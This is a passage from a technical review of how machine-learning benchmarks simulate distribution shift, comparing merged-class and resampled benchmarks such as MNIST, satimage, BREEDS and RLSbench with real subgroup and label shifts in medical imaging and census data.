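| Su and colleagues, pretraining comparison, 2026 | ImageNet-1K | No, they occur only in ImageNet-22K |
| A BREEDS task with an ImageNet-1K network | ImageNet-1K | Yes, every one |

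The mistake in the last row is easy to make. BREEDS takes all of its subcategories from ImageNet-1K, so pretraining a network on that dataset includes training it on thousands of labelled images from the target subcategories. The network learns to tell a papillon from a Persian cat before the researcher trains it on bloodhounds labelled "dog". Its accuracy on the target would show how well it can group kinds of objects that it already recognizes.

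Su and colleagues avoided this by testing pretraining only on the 25 ImageNet types. They compared a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with one that had been pretrained on ImageNet-1K and then had its features frozen. Except in the last two rows, the values below are differences between seen and unseen subcategories, in percentage points.

| | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy | 30.3 | 28.0 |
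| Loss of confidence | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Rise in calibration error | 19.2 | 12.8 |
| Confidence lost per point of accuracy, unseen subcategories | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Confidence lost per point of accuracy, corrupted images | 0.76 | 0.56 |

Pretraining hardly reduced the loss of accuracy, but it made the network's confidence more reliable. It also removed most of the contrast between unseen subcategories and corrupted images, which was one of the main findings for networks trained from scratch. Images from unseen subcategories also became easier to detect. Without pretraining, a score based on the distance between an image's features and those of the seen classes ranked unseen images as slightly more familiar than seen ones. With pretraining, it ranked a random unseen image as less familiar than a random seen one about 75% of the time. These results come from one network on one dataset, so they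 are only a first indication of how far the earlier findings apply to the pretrained networks that many people use.

Networks pretrained on images and captions from the web are also difficult to test this way. Photographs of papillons are common online, and many of their captions probably contain the word "dog", so such a network may have already learned that papillons are dogs. Checking would require searching the pretraining data, which companies often don't publish. Su and colleagues leave such models for future work, and trained their iNaturalist networks from scratch to avoid leakage from pretraining.

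A researcher can still use these networks to answer a practical question, such as whether a wildlife classifier adapted on some species of beetle will recognize others as beetles. A good result would be useful to anyone planning to deploy the network, but it would not show that the network can classify kinds of beetle it has never seen. Testing that would require species missing from the pretraining data, perhaps ones nobody had photographed when the network was trained.

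## Whether original class labels can stand in for real subgroups

Hu and colleagues used the original class labels as subcategories because their benchmarks had no subcategory labels. This treats the digits 1, 3 and 5 as subcategories of "odd", just as influenza types A, B and C are subcategories of "flu". How well a result on odd digits applies to patients with flu depends on how alike these two kinds of subcategory are.

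### Digits, soils, newsgroups and fractures

People with flu share symptoms whichever type they have, so a classifier that learns "flu" from type A should get many cases of type B right. Odd digits have no such shared features, because oddness is a property of the number, and no stroke or curve appears in 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 but not in the even digits. The satimage classes, which assign the six kinds of ground alternately by size, are even less natural because they separate similar kinds of ground. They put grey soil in one class and both damp grey soil and very damp grey soil in the other.

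Newsgroup topics fit the analogy better. The five "comp" groups all discuss computers and use much of the same vocabulary. The four "rec" groups have less in common, since two are about vehicles and two are about sport. The topic names also don't always reflect content, since three groups about religion are split among "alt", "soc" and "talk".

Real subgroups are less tidy than original class labels, as Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) show with X-rays in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A radiologist sorted 643 hip fractures by location and by how far the bone had moved, so each fracture can belong to two subgroups at once. The list of locations is incomplete, because the four locations cover at most 598 of the fractures. The grades of displacement (subtle, mild, moderate and severe) divide a continuous scale.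 Two radiologists could reasonably grade the same fracture differently, whereas few handwritten digits are halfway between a 3 and a 5.

| | Odd digits | Satimage class | "Rec" newsgroups | Hip fractures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the subcategories share | Nothing visible | Nothing but their place in a list | Some vocabulary | A broken bone in the same region |
| Can an example belong to two? | No | No | Sometimes, by cross-posting | Yes, by location and displacement |
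| Does the list cover every example? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not by location |
| Relative sizes | Nearly equal | Unequal | Nearly equal | From 5% to 50%, by location |

When subgroups overlap, a performance gap that appears in one may be due to another. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, treats race, age, breast density and imaging features as interrelated. Its model was more likely to miss abnormalities that showed architectural distortion, a disturbed pattern in the breast tissue, even after the researchers adjusted for density, race and age. This problem can't arise in a benchmark with one original label per example, because the labels divide the data in only one way.

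Whether subgroups are distinct also depends on the classifier's inputs. A laboratory test can separate influenza A from influenza B, but their symptoms are so similar that a classifier that uses only symptoms may make nearly the same errors on both. A change in the proportions of the two would then hardly affect its error rate. Digits differ in the pixels that an image classifier uses, so a change in their proportions is more likely to affect its error rate.

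In a merged benchmark, a fixed rule turns each old label into a coarse one, so the coarse labels are as accurate as the original ones. In practice, people assign coarse labels directly and may mislabel some subgroups more often than others. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". A radiologist's review found that 92% of fractures had been labelled "abnormal", but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease had.

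Some real classes are as mixed as the merged class "odd". In MURA, the "abnormal" class combines fractures, worn joints and metal hardware such as screws. An arbitrary merge may therefore be a fair model of a label that means "something is wrong", even though it is a poor model of influenza.

### What merging does to a linear model

Merging classes raised ERM's error on satimage and MNIST but lowered it on 20 Newsgroups. The change in error is a rough measure of how coherent the merged classes are.

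This comparison assumes that the class-prior experiments used the original labels. Hu and colleagues don't say so outright, but their results support it. A model that gives each of $k$ classes the same probability has a cross-entropy loss of $\log k$, which is 0.69 for two classes, 1.95 for seven and 3.00 for twenty. Example-robust training tends towards such predictions. On 20 Newsgroups, its worst-case loss was 3.0 in the class-prior experiment and 2.03 in the merged one, close to the values for twenty and seven classes. On MNIST, the losses were 1.38 and 0.69. The loss of 1.38 suggests more than two classes, because a two-class model could have got 0.69 by always answering 50/50.

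Merging classes can't make the task harder for someone who knows the original ones. Suppose a researcher trains the linear model on ten digits and then converts its answers to "odd" or "even". Every correct digit gives a correct answer, and mistaking a 3 for a 5 no longer counts as an error. The converted error is therefore at most 10.0%, the error on the ten original classes, and no digit has a higher error than before. But the model that Hu and colleagues trained directly on odd and even had an error of 13.3%. At least 3.3 points of this come from the model's limits, since a classifier using the same features can avoid them. On satimage, the error rose from 25.2% to 36.4% after merging, so at least 11.2 points come from the model's limits.

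The difference comes from the shape of each model's boundary between odd and even. The ten-digit model calculates ten linear scores, so converting its answers to odd or even gives a boundary made of many flat pieces, which can wind between scattered clusters of digits. The model trained directly on odd and even has a single flat boundary. This limitation matters less on 20 Newsgroups, because words about computers can move the score in the same direction for all five "comp" groups.

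Converting the answers can't raise the error on any original class, so it can't raise the worst-case error over mixes of those classes either. This lets us compare conversion with group-robust training, using the published results for the KL divergence with $\delta=0.5$. The last two columns of the table are upper limits, in percent.

| Dataset | ERM on merged classes, ordinary | ERM on merged classes, worst | Group-robust on merged classes, ordinary | Group-robust on merged classes, worst | ERM on original classes, converted, ordinary | ERM on original classes, converted, worst |
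|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 13.3 | 22.6 | 17.3 | 19.9 | ≤10.0 | ≤14.4 |
| Satimage | 36.4 | 62.1 | 40.7 | 50.5 | ≤25.2 | ≤39.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 19.0 | 35.6 | 23.3 | 31.1 | ≤28.9 | ≤44.1 |

On MNIST and satimage, ordinary training on the original labels would have beaten group-robust training on both measures. Hu and colleagues did not include this baseline, which needs no information beyond the subcategory labels that group-robust training already uses. On 20 Newsgroups, the limits are too loose to decide which method is better.

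Much of the sensitivity to the mix on MNIST and satimage therefore seems to come from underfitting, which happens when a model is too simple for its task. The Pearson results support this, since they imply that merging raised the standard deviation of the error from about 5 points to 9 across MNIST's ten digits, and from about 12 points to 25 across satimage's six kinds of ground. The standard deviation rose only from about 13 points to 14 across the twenty newsgroups.

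A researcher could test this explanation by training a more flexible model, such as a small neural network, on the same features and merged labels. If the error rates on the worst digits fell nearly to those of the other digits, the linear model was the cause. If one digit remained difficult, its images might resemble those of the other class. Errors on the training data would help distinguish underfitting from a shortage of examples. An underfitted model makes many mistakes on the difficult digit even in training, whereas a flexible model with too few examples often fits those examples but fails on new ones.

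In the closest existing result, Sohoni and colleagues trained a deep network to tell digits below 5 from the rest, a grouping no more natural than odd and even. Its overall accuracy was 98.7% (98.2% in another of their tables), even though they had removed 95% of the 8s. Its error was roughly a tenth of the linear model's error on odd and even digits. The comparison is loose, because the network was given whole images while the linear model had only fifty features per image, and the two tasks group the digits differently. But the result shows that an arbitrary class need not be hard for a flexible model.

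### Hidden stratification

Deep networks can still do badly on subcategories of a sensible coarse class. Hidden stratification is poor performance on a subgroup that the labels don't record, and a good average can conceal it. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) tested for it on CIFAR-100 in an expanded version of their paper. They trained a large network using only the 20 coarse classes, then measured its accuracy on each subcategory using the 100 original labels. In some coarse classes, accuracy on the worst subcategory was more than 30 points below the class average.

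To check how much of this was chance, they shuffled the subcategory labels within each coarse class and repeated the calculation. The variance between the shuffled groups was 66% lower on average, so the real subcategories differ by much more than random groups do. The remaining third is still a reason for caution, since it indicates how much spread would appear even if all subcategories were equally difficult, given that CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images for each one.

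Oakden-Rayner and colleagues identify four likely causes of hidden stratification: few examples, inaccurate labels, subtle features and misleading shortcuts. A merged benchmark can reproduce some of these more easily than others.

| Cause | Medical example | How to imitate it with merged classes |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | Model catches 91.1% of cervical hip fractures and 98.1% of all hip fractures | Delete most of a subcategory's training images |
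| Inaccurate coarse labels | AUC of 0.76 on degenerative joint disease and 0.91 on all abnormal X-rays | Give some of a subcategory's images the wrong coarse label |
| Subtle features | Model catches 90.0% of subtle hip fractures | Choose a subcategory that resembles one in another class |
| Misleading shortcut | AUC of 0.77 on collapsed lungs without a chest drain and 0.94 on those with one | Not possible by merging alone |

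The medical examples don't isolate the causes of poor performance. Degenerative joint disease, for instance, has both subtle features and inaccurate labels. The figure for subtle fractures comes from only 38 cases. Rare subgroups also aren't necessarily hard. Hardware in MURA is even rarer than degenerative disease, yet the model had an AUC of 0.98 on it. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random image without it.

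CIFAR-100 allowed a cleaner test because Oakden-Rayner and colleagues could change one thing at a time. When they deleted 75% of the dolphins from the training data, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. Deleting 75% of the mountains lowered accuracy on mountains from 90% to 71%. Randomly changing a quarter of the labels lowered accuracy by 5 points for dolphins and 17 for mountains. Although the experiment covers only two subcategories, it shows that merged classes let a researcher create a known cause and measure its effect.

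A chest drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, and 80% of the cases in the test set had one. A model can score well by recognizing the drain, but the patients who still need treatment don't have one. If a clinic used the model only on untreated patients, its AUC would be about 0.77, well below the published overall figure of 0.87.

These figures aren't exactly consistent. If every AUC used the same set of images without the condition, the overall AUC would be a weighted average of the two subgroup AUCs, $0.8\times0.94+0.2\times0.77=0.906$. The calculations may have used slightly different images or labels. The discrepancy is much smaller than the gap between the two subgroups, so it doesn't change the conclusion.

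A merged MNIST class, such as odd digits, has no equivalent of the chest drain that classifiers can use as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax in X-rays. The pixels that make a digit a 7 also make it odd, and no separate object in the image predicts the label. Imitating this kind of failure requires adding a feature that usually accompanies the class, as Waterbirds does with backgrounds.

### Recovering the subcategories with GEORGE

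When subgroups are unlabelled, a researcher has to find them first. Sohoni and colleagues' method, GEORGE, clusters a network's internal features and uses the clusters as groups for robust training. Standard clustering often missed small groups, so GEORGE divides each coarse class more finely and then discards clusters that look spurious.

They give a simple argument for why the clusters might reveal failures. If two subcategories had identical distributions in the network's features, the final layer would make errors at the same rate on both. A difference in error rate therefore means that the features separate the subcategories at least partly, and a larger difference means more separation. Their theory also assumes that each subcategory forms its own Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of points. Digits may come close to this, but grades of displacement along a continuous scale probably don't.

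GEORGE improved results on the constructed digit task but not on the medical one. The medical images come from the ISIC skin cancer collection and show malignant and benign lesions. About half of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. About half of the benign images without a patch show lesions that doctors could diagnose only with a biopsy.

| Task and measure | ERM | GEORGE | Group DRO with true subcategories |
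|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, accuracy on the worst digit | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| Digits, overall accuracy | 98.7% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Skin lesions, AUC without a patch | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |
| Skin lesions, AUC for the biopsy group | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |
| Skin lesions, overall AUC | 0.957 | 0.927 | 0.933 |

On the digits, GEORGE achieved about 60% of the gain that the true labels made possible. On the skin lesions, even the true labels didn't help, so poor clustering can't be the main reason for the failure. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish subcategories that do badly because they are rare from those that are inherently hard because they resemble another class. Robust training can help with rarity but can't supply information missing from the image. Benign lesions that doctors could not diagnose by eye are likely to be inherently hard. On the digits, Sohoni and colleagues created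 the difficulty by removing most of the 8s, and robust training can correct that kind of problem.

GEORGE's largest reported gain, 22 points, came from a Waterbirds run in which the rare combinations of bird and background were more common in the validation data than in the training data. This made it easier to choose a good version of the model. With the same mix in both, the gain was about 13 points.

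The clusters also showed that the average performance on skin lesions was too optimistic. With ordinary training, the worst cluster had an AUC of 0.893, much closer to the biopsy group's 0.875 than to the overall 0.957. A developer with no subgroup labels would have seen the problem from the clusters, even though retraining didn't solve it.

### Does merging make discovery look easy?

Arbitrary merges may well make methods such as GEORGE look better than they would on real subgroups. Odd digits have no common feature, so a network probably has to recognize something close to each individual digit before it can classify an image as odd. Its features will then contain a cluster for each digit that an algorithm can find. A network that learns "dog" can rely on features that all breeds share, so it has less need to separate the breeds. Subcategories may therefore be easiest to recover in the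 least natural classes.

Sohoni and colleagues' results support this only in part. In 80% of runs on the digits, GEORGE found a cluster that contained at least 74% of the 8s, and at least 54% of the images in that cluster were 8s, even though 8s made up only 1.2% of their coarse class. On the skin lesions, 70% of runs produced a cluster that contained at least 92% of the biopsy group, and at least 77% of the images in that cluster belonged to the group. The biopsy group was much larger, at 23% of the benign images, so the two results are hard to rank, but they do show that some real subgroups are easy to find.

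Blond men in CelebA were much harder to find. The best cluster contained 88% of them, but they made up only 14% of it, compared with 6% of all blond people in the data. When Sohoni and colleagues instead used features from a network pretrained on a large image collection, the proportion rose to 93%, and worst-group accuracy after retraining rose from 53.7% to 87.3%. On the other datasets, these features gave worse results than GEORGE's own. How easy a subgroup is to find therefore depends on the features as well as the subgroup, so success on merged digits may not carry over to a new dataset or network.

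Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had equally mixed results with a simpler clustering method. Among images of collapsed lungs, 84% of those in the cluster with few errors showed a chest drain, compared with 17% in the cluster with many errors. On MURA, the method failed to separate the known subgroups. Degenerative disease made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason to expect such failures. It points out that training encourages networks to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the label. Clustering the networks' features is therefore a poor way to look for that variation. This is consistent with Sohoni and colleagues' argument that different errors imply some separation, because subgroups can differ enough to produce different error rates and still overlap too much to form visible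 clusters, as the blond men did with the original features.

CIFAR-100 would allow a direct test. A researcher could merge its 100 classes into the usual 20 coarse classes and, separately, into 20 random ones, train the same network on each version, and compare how well the resulting clusters match the original labels. If the match were much better with the random classes, results from parity and similar merges would be much weaker evidence about real subgroups. The researcher should also repeat the test with subcategories of unequal size, because rare groups are harder to find and often matter more.

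Even a fair test of this kind would assume that the original labels are the right subgroups to look for. In 60% of runs, GEORGE split the 7s into two clusters with different writing styles. These styles could matter if the mix of writers changed, even though the split looks like a mistake when compared with the ten digit labels. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes the same problem in medical imaging, where the groups a model fails on don't always match the patient information that developers have recorded.

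One response is to avoid naming the subgroups. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) keeps a trained network's features and replaces its final layer with several prototypes per class. A prototype is a point in feature space, and an image tends to receive the class of the prototypes closest to it. Training penalizes similarity between prototypes of the same class so that they can cover different subgroups without anyone deciding how many there are. On nine datasets, including the Living-17 task from BREEDS, the method often had higher worst-group accuracy than the best earlier methods. But calculating worst-group accuracy still requires subgroup labels for the test data, so a failure on an unlabelled subgroup would not show up in the score.

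## The assumption that each subcategory looks the same in training and test

Constructed shifts satisfy the fixed-conditional assumption by design. When a researcher randomly splits MNIST's 9s between source and target, the two sets can differ only by sampling noise, even in unlabelled properties such as slant or stroke thickness.

In use, several ordinary changes could break the assumption:

- New equipment. A hospital replaces its X-ray machine, and the same kind of fracture now produces a sharper image with different contrast.
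- Changed recording practice. Ilan Ber and Haramaty (2020), in *Domain Adaptation in Highly Imbalanced and Overlapping Datasets*, consider a program that questions patients about their symptoms. If its developers change the questions, the recorded symptoms of each illness change, even though the illnesses don't.
- Changed labelling practice. Doctors start to diagnose a disease at an earlier stage, so the class now contains milder cases.
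- A changing mix inside a subcategory. Ilan Ber and Haramaty point out that viral respiratory infections include infections of the nose and of the throat, and that their proportions can vary between populations and over time.

Several of these can happen together. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, give the example of COVID-19. The treatments, the ages of the patients and the genetic make-up of the virus changed along with the share of people infected. The assumption can fail even when a disease becomes more or less common, which is the standard example of class-prior shift.

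New methods still rely on this assumption. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) assumes that $p(x|y)$ stays fixed and reports better estimates than maximum-likelihood adaptation on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Those results apply to a new population only if the assumption holds there.

### The level of the labels

When the mix of odd digits changes, so does $p(x|\text{odd})$, even if each digit looks the same as before. Methods that adapt to new class priors can therefore give wrong answers.

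Suppose a classifier labels as odd 95% of 1s, 3s, 7s and 9s, 70% of 5s, and 10% of even digits. If all digits are equally common in the source, it labels $(4\times95\%+70\%)/5=90\%$ of the odd digits as odd. Black-box estimation, which works out the class shares from how often the classifier predicts each class, treats the 90% and the 10% as fixed.

Now suppose that half of the target is odd and every odd digit is a 5. The classifier says "odd" for $0.5\times70\%+0.5\times10\%=40\%$ of the images, and the estimated share of odd digits is

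$$\frac{0.40-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=37.5\%.$$

The true share is 50%. Collecting more target images won't help, because the estimate will settle ever more firmly on 37.5%.

In general, if $\pi$ is the true odd share and $t$ is the rate at which the classifier says "odd" for the target's odd digits, the estimate approaches

$$\pi\,\frac{t-0.10}{0.80}.$$

If half of the target digits are odd, the estimate can range from 37.5%, when every odd digit is a 5, to 53.1%, when none are. If the classifier recognized all five odd digits equally well, $t$ would always be 90% and the estimate would be right for any mix of them. Black-box estimation therefore requires only that the distribution of the classifier's predictions within each class stay the same, which is a weaker condition than a fixed $p(x|\text{odd})$.

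Treating each digit as its own class would also solve the problem. A classifier that distinguishes all ten digits could estimate the share of each, and the shares of the odd digits would add up to 50%. This requires source data with subcategory labels, which hospital records may lack even though a benchmark has them.

*Quantification under prior probability shift* (2018) describes a way to check this assumption without target labels. If the assumption holds, the classifier's scores on the target must be a mixture of its scores on the two source classes, so a researcher can reject the assumption when no mixture fits. But the paper acknowledges that a mixture can also fit when the assumption is false. That happens here if the classifier reports only "odd" or "even". If it instead reported scores, and gave most 5s but few other digits a score near 0.6, the target would contain more scores near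 0.6 than any mixture of the source classes would.

The check is much easier with labels from the target. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) uses labelled training and target data to test separately for changes in the inputs, the class shares, the inputs within each class, and the classes given the inputs. In the example, even 50 labelled odd digits from the target would probably be enough. The classifier would classify about 35 of them as odd instead of the expected 45, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

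### When the correct answer changes

So far, the new mix has changed how often the classifier is right, but it can also change which answer is most likely to be right for a particular image. Consider a badly written digit with a likelihood of 0.6 under "9", 0.4 under "4" and practically zero under everything else. The probability that it is odd depends on how common each digit is:

$$q(\text{odd}|x)=\frac{\sum_{z\ \text{odd}}q(z)\,p(x|z)}{\sum_{z}q(z)\,p(x|z)}.$$

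When all digits have equal shares, the probability of "odd" is $0.6/(0.6+0.4)=0.60$, so the best answer is "odd". If the share of 9s halves and the share of 4s doubles, the probability falls to $0.3/(0.3+0.8)=0.27$ and the best answer becomes "even", even though the image and the typical appearance of a 9 or a 4 have not changed.

Correcting for the class priors may miss this entirely. Suppose 9s fall from 10% to 5% of the images and the other odd digits rise to 11.25% each, while 4s rise to 20% and the other even digits fall to 7.5% each. Half of the images are still odd, so the correction multiplies every probability by one and the answer stays at 0.60.

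If no image could belong to subcategories of two different coarse classes, every image would be certainly odd or certainly even, and changing the mix of subcategories, and so the weights in the formula, would not change the correct answer. Subcategories within a coarse class could still overlap, because an image that could be a 3 or a 5 is odd either way. Researchers call this kind of shift a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but $p(y|x)$, the probability of each class for a given input, does not.

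Under a covariate shift, the same rule is right for every mix of subcategories, and a sufficiently flexible model with enough data could learn it. A linear model may still be able to classify some digits correctly only by misclassifying others. When subcategories of different classes overlap, the best rule depends on the mix, so no fixed classifier is best for all of them.

People can read nearly all handwritten digits, so changing the mix of digits rarely changes the correct answer. By contrast, Ilan Ber and Haramaty note that the same list of symptoms often fits several conditions, some far more common than others, so a classifier can at best assign probabilities. Those probabilities depend heavily on how common each condition is. An experiment on odd and even digits can show how well a method handles a changed mix of inputs, but it gives little evidence of how the method would handle conditions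 whose symptoms overlap.

### Changes recorded in real tables

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined how often $p(y|x)$ changes in real data. They compared 22 methods on five tables of US census and traffic data, mostly by training on data from one place and testing on data from another. They then looked at 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points.

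For each pair, they split the drop in accuracy into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a different relation between inputs and outcome. They did this by comparing source and target on a shared distribution of inputs, which gives most weight to the kinds of people common in both. Since the distribution of inputs is the same, any remaining difference in accuracy must come from the relation.

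The changed relation was the main cause of the drop in most pairs. The share is 80% in the paper's introduction, but in the detailed results the relation accounts for over half of the drop in 87.2% of pairs. Liu and colleagues selected these pairs for their large drops, so the proportion could be different for milder shifts.

The table shows seven of their tests. The last column gives the $R^2$ of a straight line that predicts a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. A value of 1 would mean a perfect prediction.

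| Task | Source → target | Drop in accuracy, points | Part due to changed relation | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mobility | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health coverage | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
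| Public health coverage | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last row is a shift that Liu and colleagues constructed from people in California, drawing 80% of the source from the younger group and 80% of the target from the older one. Because age is itself an input, the chance of a high income for a person of a given age and description was the same in both sets, and the whole drop came from the change in inputs. More generally, resampling a table by one of its input columns cannot change the relation between inputs and outcome. That relation did change in all five of the shifts between places.

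Source accuracy predicted target accuracy well in the constructed test but poorly in most of the shifts between places. The ranking of the algorithms also changed considerably from one shift to another. A researcher who tested only on the constructed shift could easily conclude that the best model on the source is also the best one to deploy.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables explain many of the changes. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and colleagues tried adding one to the income data, a census question about how well a person speaks English. Accuracy had fallen from 81.7% in California to 71.4% in Puerto Rico. With the extra column, it fell only from 81.8% to 79.7%. If $c$ is the missing variable, the relation that the model sees is

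$$p(y|x)=\sum_c p(c|x)\,p(y|x,c).$$

Even if $p(y|x,c)$ is the same everywhere, $p(y|x)$ changes when the mix of $c$ does. Much of the apparent change in the relation between $x$ and $y$ was therefore probably a shift in subcategories that the original table didn't record. This evidence covers only one variable and one pair of places. However, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which tested 7,650 shifts between places in three census tables, also names missing variables as a reason such changes are common in tables.

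Measuring these changes is harder when outcomes are noisy. In a simulation in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), the true change in the relation was 1.0. The estimate was close when the noise was half that size, but at the highest noise level it was 10.3 too large. Precise percentages for outcomes such as income therefore deserve some caution, although Liu and colleagues used a different method.

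These findings limit what a resampled UCI table can show. Resampling the classes does change $p(y|x)$, but only in one way:

$$\frac{q(1|x)}{q(0|x)}=\frac{q(1)/p(1)}{q(0)/p(0)}\cdot\frac{p(1|x)}{p(0|x)}.$$

If resampling raises the share of high earners from 25% to 40%, the odds of a high income double for everybody. The change between California and Puerto Rico was uneven, and was especially large for college-educated people in business and educational jobs. Resampling the two income classes could not reproduce that unevenness, so a method that does well on a resampled version of adult, the UCI income table that Hu and colleagues used, could still do badly in Puerto Rico.

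Splitting the table by sex and race instead may not help much. Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest sex and race group in the adult table and tested it on the smallest. It did nearly as well as a model trained on the smallest group, and they found the same in four other common tables. The relation between inputs and income seems to have been similar in both groups, so this split is also a mild test.

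A change in the relation between inputs and labels can also make a model's performance harder to predict. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) compared several estimators of performance on a new population and found that all of them became more biased as the target's $p(y|x)$ moved away from the source's.

### Combining recorded and constructed shifts

RLSbench tests adaptation methods when both the class shares and the examples within each class change. Garg and colleagues started from 14 image, text and tabular datasets that already contain shifts. These include tumour images from different hospitals, satellite images from different regions and years, and the four BREEDS tasks. The datasets gave 56 pairs of source and target. Class shares differed little within each pair, so they resampled the target to change its class shares and left the source alone.

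They drew the new shares from Dirichlet distributions at four levels of severity and also kept the original shares. With two random seeds per setting, this produced $56\times5\times2=560$ pairs. Their severity parameter $\alpha$ is the total over all classes, whereas Lipton and colleagues set it for each class separately. So by the published formula, $\alpha=10$ with ten equal classes is the same as $\alpha=1$ in the earlier MNIST tests.

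Garg and colleagues trained over 30,000 models with 13 methods. The baseline trains on source data alone, while the other methods also use unlabelled target data. Some try to make the network's features similar for source and target data, some train the network on its own predictions for the target data, and others adjust only a few parameters of a trained network.

These methods often did better than the baseline when the class shares hardly changed, but on the image datasets, all but one of the popular methods did worse than the baseline when the shares changed most. A test with fixed class shares would have made most of them look safer than they are.

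Garg and colleagues then added two corrections to each method:

1. During training, draw equally often from every class. The target has no labels, so the classifier's current predictions take their place.
2. After training, estimate the target's class shares and use them to adjust the classifier's probabilities.

Together, the corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when class shares changed a lot, and changed it by less than 0.5 points when the shares stayed the same. The second correction uses estimators that assume a fixed $p(x|y)$, including the one by Azizzadenesheli and colleagues. RLSbench breaks that assumption by design, but the estimates were evidently still good enough to help on average.

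For three methods, however, the second correction slightly lowered accuracy on images when the shares had barely moved. It did not do so on BREEDS, the hospital images or a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, which Garg and colleagues call "benign" compared with the other image shifts. How well the correction works seems to depend on how the classes have changed, and the researchers leave a mathematical account of this to future work.

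The best method depended on the type of data. With the corrections, a method that trains on its own predictions did best on images, and one that aligns features did best on tables. On text, the baseline with adjusted probabilities did best. Results also depended on when training stopped. Choosing the stopping point by accuracy on labelled target data, which a real user would not have, changed results by about 2 points on images and 8 on tables. These differences are as large as many of the gains from the corrections, so results from papers with different stopping rules are hard to compare.

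RLSbench is a harder test than resampled MNIST, but its class shares are still artificial. Garg and colleagues drew them at random, so the shares are unrelated to the changes inside the classes. During an epidemic, the two can have a common cause, such as a new variant of a virus that makes more people ill and also changes their symptoms.

### Letting a few features shift with the class

Instead of assuming that everything within a class stays the same, a researcher can allow a few features to change along with the class. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, call this sparse joint shift. If $a$ stands for the few features that may shift, $y$ for the class and $x$ for the remaining features, the assumption is

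$$q(x|y,a)=p(x|y,a).$$

This is the fixed-conditional assumption again, with each combination of $y$ and $a$ treated as a subcategory. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues had suggested a similar assumption for combinations of disease and living conditions. In Chen and colleagues' example of customers leaving a company, the share who leave may rise in some states and fall in others, but among the customers in a given state who leave, the other features keep the same distribution.

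With this assumption, unlabelled data can still determine the class shares. If symptoms differ enough between ill and healthy older people, the symptoms recorded for older people in the target show how many of them are ill. This fails when too many features may shift, because too few stable ones remain to tell the classes apart. Chen and colleagues' conditions can't hold if more than half of the features may shift.

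Their method looks for weights that depend only on the class and a few features, and that make the reweighted source match the target's inputs. They first tried it on COVID-19 test records with a shift they constructed. In the source, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive, while in the target 50% of younger people and 80% of older people did. The model's accuracy differed by 15.5 points between source and target. Their method estimated this gap at 16.7 points, black-box estimation at 26.3, and a method that assumes covariate shift at 1.6.

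Chen and colleagues constructed the data to meet the assumption, so their tests on three census datasets with recorded shifts are more informative. Two of the shifts are between states and one is between years. The table gives the typical error in the estimated accuracy gap, in percentage points.

| Method | Employment, by state | Income, by state | Insurance, by year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse joint shift, continuous version | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
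| Sparse joint shift, discrete version | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Black-box estimation | 5.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Covariate shift | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

The new method usually had the smallest error, although on insurance the discrete version did slightly worse than black-box estimation. The smaller error suggests that the assumption was closer to the truth in these tables than the two stricter ones, but it doesn't prove that the assumption was true.

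*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) describes a simpler procedure for when the shifting features are known. It divides the data by those features, for instance into groups by age and sex, applies black-box estimation within each group, and combines the results. The procedure also provides a check on class-prior shift, because if $p(x|y)$ is fixed, the combined estimate should agree with one calculated from all the data at once.

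Agreement between the two totals is not enough, however. *A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) gives an example in which a disease affects 20% of people up to 40 years old and 40% of those over 40 in the source, but 10% and 50% in the target. The two age groups are equally large, so the overall share is 30% in both populations. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy at any age. It flags 31% of people in both the source and the target, so nothing seems to have changed. Estimating the total with or without the age groups gives 30% either way, and the shift appears only in the separate estimates for each group, 10% and 50%.

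Teisseyre and Mielniczuk call this case conditional probability shift: the class shares change for given values of $a$, while $p(x|y,a)$ stays fixed. They correct the classifier's probabilities using the ratio of the new share to the old one within each group:

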